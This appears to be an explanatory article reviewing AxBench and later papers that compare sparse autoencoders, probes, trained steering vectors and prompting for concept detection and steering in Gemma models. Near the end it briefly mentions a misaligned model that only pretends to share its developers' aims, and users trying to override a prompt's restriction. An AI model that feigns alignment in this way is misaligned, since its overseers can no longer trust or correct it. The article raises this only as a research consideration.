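| ReFT-r1 | training examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | training examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
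| SAE-A | training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | training examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | training examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | training examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

### Detection: mostly a problem of finding the feature

DiffMean has the highest average, but the probe and ReFT-r1 are within 0.004 of it, so the three are effectively tied. The SAE is far behind at 0.695. Choosing the feature with labelled data, as SAE-A does, raises the score to 0.917 and closes about nine tenths of the gap to DiffMean. So the SAEs usually did contain a good detector for the concept, but it was a different feature from the one labelled with that concept.

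The test may also be easier than it looks. A classifier that only counts the words in a text, without using Gemma, scored 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A. Vocabulary alone is enough to get most answers right, despite the hard negatives, so a high score is weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

A detector can also have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms when a concept is rare. If 1% of texts contain the concept, and the detector flags 90% of those texts and 10% of the others, about 11 in 12 of its flags will be wrong. The AxBench code therefore includes a second version of the test, with 100 negative examples for each positive one.

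### Steering: what the title leaves out

For steering, prompting and DiffMean outperformed the SAE, but LAT, PCA and the linear probe did worse than it. The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is therefore true of only some of the simple baselines tested for steering.

DiffMean's lead over the SAE is also modest. It scored 0.297 to the SAE's 0.177 at layer 10 of the 2B model, but only 0.158 to 0.140 at layer 31 of the 9B model. In concept-by-concept comparisons with the SAE, counting a tie as half a win, DiffMean won about 59% of the time, ReFT-r1 about 82%, and prompting more than 90%. Prompting, finetuning and ReFT-r1 therefore provide much stronger evidence against SAEs as a steering tool than DiffMean does.

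The probe was one of the best detectors but the worst steering method in the table. This can happen because detection and steering work best with different directions. Suppose a representation has two numbers. A concept adds 2 to the first, and something unrelated adds the same random amount to both. DiffMean finds (2, 0), because the random part averages out. A probe detects the concept better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first removes the random part. But steering with (1, −1) also pushes the second number down, which the concept never does in real text. Bhalla and colleagues call this problem the "predict/control discrepancy". Wu and colleagues may have made it worse by tuning methods used for both tasks only on detection.

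The same discrepancy probably explains why SAE-A did not improve steering. Its features were much better detectors than the labelled ones but steered slightly worse, scoring 0.157 against 0.165. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, which fixes a feature's activation at a set value instead of adding to the representation, but it did no better than addition on Gemma. Choosing features by their labels or detection scores did not turn up good steering features, though the SAEs may still have contained some. Later work got higher scores by choosing features another way.

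Wu and colleagues describe ReFT-r1 as "competitive on both tasks". For steering, that's generous:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at one layer of the 2B model, but on the 9B model it scored about half as high, probably because the larger model is better at following odd instructions, which helps prompting but not steering with a vector. LoReFT was roughly level with prompting on the 2B model and also fell behind on the 9B model. Prompting scores differ between layers of the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts. Even prompting got less than half of the available points on average.

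ReFT-r1 has practical advantages over a prompt. A user can adjust the steering strength with one number and use the same direction to check whether a text contains the concept. Wu and colleagues also trained ReFT-r1 and DiffMean directions for about 16,000 concepts, to give researchers a dictionary as large as a typical SAE's. The data for such a dictionary costs less than a cent per concept, or under $160 in total. People can browse the ReFT-r1 dictionary for layer 20 of the 9B model on Neuronpedia, as they would an SAE.

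### Labels, labelled data and the judge

Wu and colleagues concede that the automatic labels are shallow, and this hurts the SAE far more than the other methods. If a label describes a feature badly, GPT-4o-mini still writes examples that fit the label, DiffMean learns from those examples, and the judge checks the output against the same label. The SAE is judged against that label too, but its feature doesn't match it. SAE-A gets around the bad label for detection, but its method of choosing a feature isn't designed for steering.

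The supervised methods also had 144 examples of each concept, while the SAE had only a description. This put the SAE at a disadvantage against DiffMean and ReFT-r1. It can't explain the result for prompting, which also used no labelled examples, though GPT-4o-mini did write the prompt. Examples are also so cheap that someone who already knows which concept they want has little reason not to use them. AxBench starts from a list of concepts, so it doesn't test the main appeal of SAEs, which is that they don't need one.

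Two further objections concern the particular SAEs used. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of both models, but the SAEs for the 2B model came from its base version, before instruction tuning. This probably didn't matter much for steering, because the 9B model's SAEs came from its instruction-tuned version and the average steering score was about the same on both models, 0.164 and 0.166. Jørgensen and Hansen note that Wu and colleagues used less sparse SAEs than they could have, because Neuronpedia already had labels for the less sparse ones. In a less sparse SAE, more features are active at a time, and each one may be harder to describe in a few words.

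GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts and also judged the results, so its ratings could be biased toward the kind of text its own prompts produce. Wu and colleagues compared its ratings with those of five people, who each rated 30 replies from six methods on the 9B model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, which had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. In *MetaSteer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and one human rater scored 50 outputs, half of them from AxBench, and their agreement was about 0.70.

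So the judge was about as good as another person, but people agreed only moderately on these ratings. Random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of replies per method, so it can't explain the large gap between prompting and the SAE. The gap between SAE and SAE-A is not good evidence of a real difference. A consistent bias in the judge would not average out, and 30 replies per person are too few to rule out a small one.

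AxBench also measures few side effects. It marks a steered reply down for being off topic or badly written, but it doesn't test whether a method makes the model worse at mathematics or easier to trick into harmful answers. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models with eleven measures of side effects, including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Some newer methods made the models express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but each of these also did more damage on average.

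## 2025 and 2026: replies to AxBench and Wu's later work

AxBench's low steering scores for SAEs could mean that SAEs steer badly, or that the benchmark used the wrong features. It chose features by their Neuronpedia labels, which describe the texts that activate a feature, not what a model writes when someone amplifies it. Two papers have since repeated the test with other ways of choosing or labelling features. Both report much higher scores, but their sets of concepts differ from AxBench's.

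### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make a model produce certain words. When they strongly amplified a feature that is active on the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature made the model write readable sentences about hair, although words for hair did not activate it.

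Their output score tells the two kinds apart without labelled data. They first use the logit lens to translate the feature's decoder direction into the 20 tokens it should promote. Then they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified, and find which of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions. They compute

(1 − r/V) × p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the value without the amplification. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is nearly 1 for any token the model is likely to choose, and the score is roughly the token's probability. The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005.

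Arad and colleagues then steered the 9B model with AxBench's features, leaving out those with low output scores. The table compares their results with AxBench's.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
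| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but much of it appeared in their own rerun before any filtering. The strictest filter multiplied the rerun's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31, where about three quarters of the gain over AxBench was unrelated to the output score.

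Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher scores in the rerun. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. The order of averaging probably mattered too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each reply, while Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test replies. Suppose one reply gets 0, 2 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another gets 2, 2 and 0. AxBench scores both replies 0. Averaging first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. For the same ratings, averaging first can raise the score but never lower it, and the other methods' scores, copied from AxBench, weren't calculated this way.

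Filtering also removes a concept from the SAE's average when its feature fails the filter, while the scores for prompting and ReFT-r1 still cover all 500 concepts at each layer. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained. The dip at layer 20, from 0.373 to 0.338, before the jump to 0.546 suggests that the averages are noisy and may rest on few concepts. A fairer test would score every method only on the concepts that passed.

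The paper's comparisons with other methods also overstate how well the filtered SAEs did. Arad and colleagues write that filtered SAEs had the best score of any representation-based method at layer 31, but this leaves out LoReFT, which scored 0.764. They also write that the SAEs reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but that percentage is relative to LoRA's 0.602, and ReFT-r1 and LoReFT both scored higher than LoRA at that layer.

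Still, the paper gives good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than others and that a quick check can help find them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found a better check. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how much amplifying a feature changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing features this way gave steering scores 52.52% higher on average than choosing them by output score.

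Wang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs with clearer features steer better. They measured clarity by how well a language model could predict, from a feature's description, which texts would activate it. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the clearer features steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they kept only the features that passed their own check, this relationship disappeared. A good description is therefore a poor predictor of steering, which supports the objection to how AxBench chose its features. But neither check helps someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept whose feature doesn't pass.

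### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag their questions with topics like "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and tested how well a high share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches.

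Jørgensen and Hansen steered the 9B model with these features at layers 17 and 32, and scored the replies with AxBench's three ratings. On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored around 0.6. But prompting also improved and stayed ahead. They acknowledge in the paper that the end of its title, "Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines", is not true of prompting.

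The improvement in prompting suggests that the concepts were easier. "Baseball" is a simpler request than many Neuronpedia labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen mention this as a possible reason. LoRA would probably have done better on these concepts too, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared the SAEs with LoRA's old score on AxBench's concepts.

Easier concepts explain only part of the gain. On the concept rating alone, the selected features scored almost as high as prompting, while random features with Neuronpedia labels scored much lower. The features the new method selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. So the method seems to find features that steer well, although the output score contributed only a little to this.

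If the concept ratings are nearly equal, most of prompting's remaining lead must come from relevance and fluency. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering with a feature as "controlled damage". Their method also needs a large collection of labelled posts, so it loses an advantage that SAEs have over supervised methods.

In both papers, the test covers only concepts whose features pass the selection, but AxBench kept a concept even if its feature turned out to be useless. The replies show that AxBench underestimated the best SAE features, but not that an SAE is a good choice for someone who already has a concept in mind.

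### SAEs for uses other than steering

AxBench was part of a wider loss of confidence in SAEs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, also reported negative results. Simple linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than probes built on SAE features, especially on kinds of data missing from the training set. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

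Anthropic continued to use SAEs to study its models. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, the company's researchers used SAE features and other methods to examine the model's representations while it misbehaved.

Jørgensen and Hansen defended this kind of use a month later. They consider SAEs more useful in research than in production. Researchers can use steering to test whether a feature's label is right. If the label fits only because of a quirk in the dataset, amplifying the feature shouldn't make the model write about the labelled topic. For this use, AxBench's detection results matter more than its steering scores, which are not much of an argument against it. The detection results suggest that many of the published labels belong to the wrong features.

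### RePS: training on pairs of replies

Wu returned to trained vectors in the next steering paper, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods did worse than prompting partly because of how researchers trained them. Methods such as LoReFT learn to make a reply with the concept more likely, but not to prefer it to an ordinary reply to the same instruction. The new method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), learns this preference from 72 pairs of such replies for each concept.

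RePS processes each pair in two ways. First it adds the vector w to the model's representations at a randomly chosen strength and computes

Δ⁺ = β × S − O

where S is the average log-probability per token of the steered reply and O is that of the ordinary reply. The weight β is at least 1, and is larger if the unmodified model finds the steered reply unlikely. Then RePS removes the direction w from the representation h:

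h − max(0, h · w) × w/‖w‖²

If w = (2, 0) and h = (3, 1), this gives (0, 1). If h points away from w, it stays the same. With the direction removed, RePS computes Δ⁻ in the same way but with the two replies swapped, so that the ordinary reply should now be more likely. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the sigmoid. If β is 1, S is −1 and O is −1.5, then Δ⁺ is 0.5 and the first term is 0.47. If S and O trade values, Δ⁺ is −0.5 and the term rises to 0.97. Training lowers the loss by making the steered reply more likely when the vector is present and the ordinary reply more likely when its direction is absent.

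"Reference-free" means the loss doesn't penalise the steered model for moving away from the original model, unlike the loss in BiPO, an earlier preference method. Wu and colleagues reasoned that the original model would almost never bring the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer about programming, so keeping the steered model close to it works against steering. BiPO vectors scored no more than 0.22 on the 2B and 9B models, while RePS vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.89.

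Wu and colleagues also trained LoRA and LoReFT with the new loss. The table gives AxBench's overall steering score.

| Model | Prompting | Vector, old loss | Vector, RePS | LoRA, RePS | LoReFT, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
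| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.759 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 | 0.950 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 | 0.982 | 0.436 |

The tests on the two Gemma-3 models used only 100 concepts and allowed longer replies, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those above them.

On the 2B model, the best RePS version beat prompting at both layers. From 9B upwards, the best version reached only 71% to 83% of prompting's score. A single vector did best on the two largest models, while LoReFT got much worse.

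The new loss also accounted for only part of the progress. Wu and colleagues trained vectors on the old loss with the same careful tuning and random strengths, and RePS beat them by 0.104 at layer 20 of the 9B model but by only 0.041 on the 27B model. Even a vector trained on the old loss scored higher on the 9B model than Arad and colleagues' filtered SAEs. RePS vectors were also generally more robust than prompts at keeping a concept out of replies when users tried to override the restriction.

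### Steering and prompting in 2026

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the newer methods that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage to the model. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests of May 2026, prompting was still ahead on AxBench's overall score. So the newer methods match prompting on a small model, or when only the strength of the concept matters, but there is little evidence that they match it overall on larger models.

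All of these tests used open models far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Prompting beat steering by more on the 9B model than on the 2B model, so steering probably trails prompting on the leading models too.

A steering vector can be useful even if it scores lower than prompting. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about training vectors on very little data, cites AxBench as evidence that prompting works well, but adds that prompting may fail on a misaligned model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. AxBench doesn't test this case, because its models have no reason to resist the instruction.

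### Finding circuits without an SAE

At Transluce, Wu worked on finding circuits, another task for which researchers often use SAEs. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at ICML 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues compared circuits of SAE features with circuits of ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

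Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder examples, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". To score a neuron, they took the difference between its values on the singular and plural versions of a sentence. They multiplied this by the gradient, which estimates how strongly a small change in the neuron affects the preference for the right verb.

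They then kept the neurons with the highest scores and fixed all the others at their average values. With about 200 neurons kept, the model's preference for the correct verb was almost as strong as normal. When they fixed only those 200, the preference almost disappeared.

This circuit was about as small as those made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse because they used the MLP's output, after a matrix has compressed it. Arora and colleagues used the longer list of values before compression, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They removed the remaining difference in size with a better way of computing the gradient, which treats the model's non-linear steps as linear for the given sentence. Using the neurons directly also removes the need to train an SAE and avoids the errors it makes when it rebuilds a representation.

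The attention heads continued to work normally, so the 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism. Agreement is also a simple task, so Arora and colleagues tried questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group never changed its top answer. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

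These results partly reverse the move from neurons to directions in Wu's 2023 work. A concept can still be spread over many neurons, but a few hundred were enough for these behaviours. Arora and colleagues admit that this is still too many for a person to interpret easily, but they want researchers to compare every new SAE-like method with plain neurons, and write that "it seems prudent to exhaust the neuron basis first".

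### Wu on how to judge a method

Wu (2025) gave similar advice about steering in a July blog post, *On representation steering*, telling researchers to "always start with a simple (i.e., prompting) baseline". Wu described the methods published since AxBench as "showing promise but not representing breakthroughs".

In the post, Wu also challenges the common argument that steering vectors are worth using because they need few computing resources. Wu estimated memory use for a typical model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens. A steering vector takes up about 0.02% as much memory as the model needs to keep track of the text, while a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5%. The prompt's share is still small, and it shrinks as the text gets longer. Wu adds that vectors require extra files and work to integrate.

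Some of the post's figures are too favourable to prompting. Wu writes that a prompt of up to 400 tokens adds less than 1% to memory use beyond 16,000 tokens, but by the post's formula it adds about 2.4% at 16,000 tokens. This doesn't change the main point, that researchers who present efficiency as an advantage should measure it. Wu still expects steering to be useful where a prompt would be too easy to override.

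Wu wrote the post before completing a PhD dissertation in 2026 and moving to Google DeepMind, so some of the views in it may have changed. The joint papers suggest that Wu applies the same standard to other areas of interpretability, although it is unclear from them which ideas were Wu's. AxBench and the circuits paper both compared SAEs with simpler alternatives, and in the RePS paper Wu and colleagues applied the standard to their own method.
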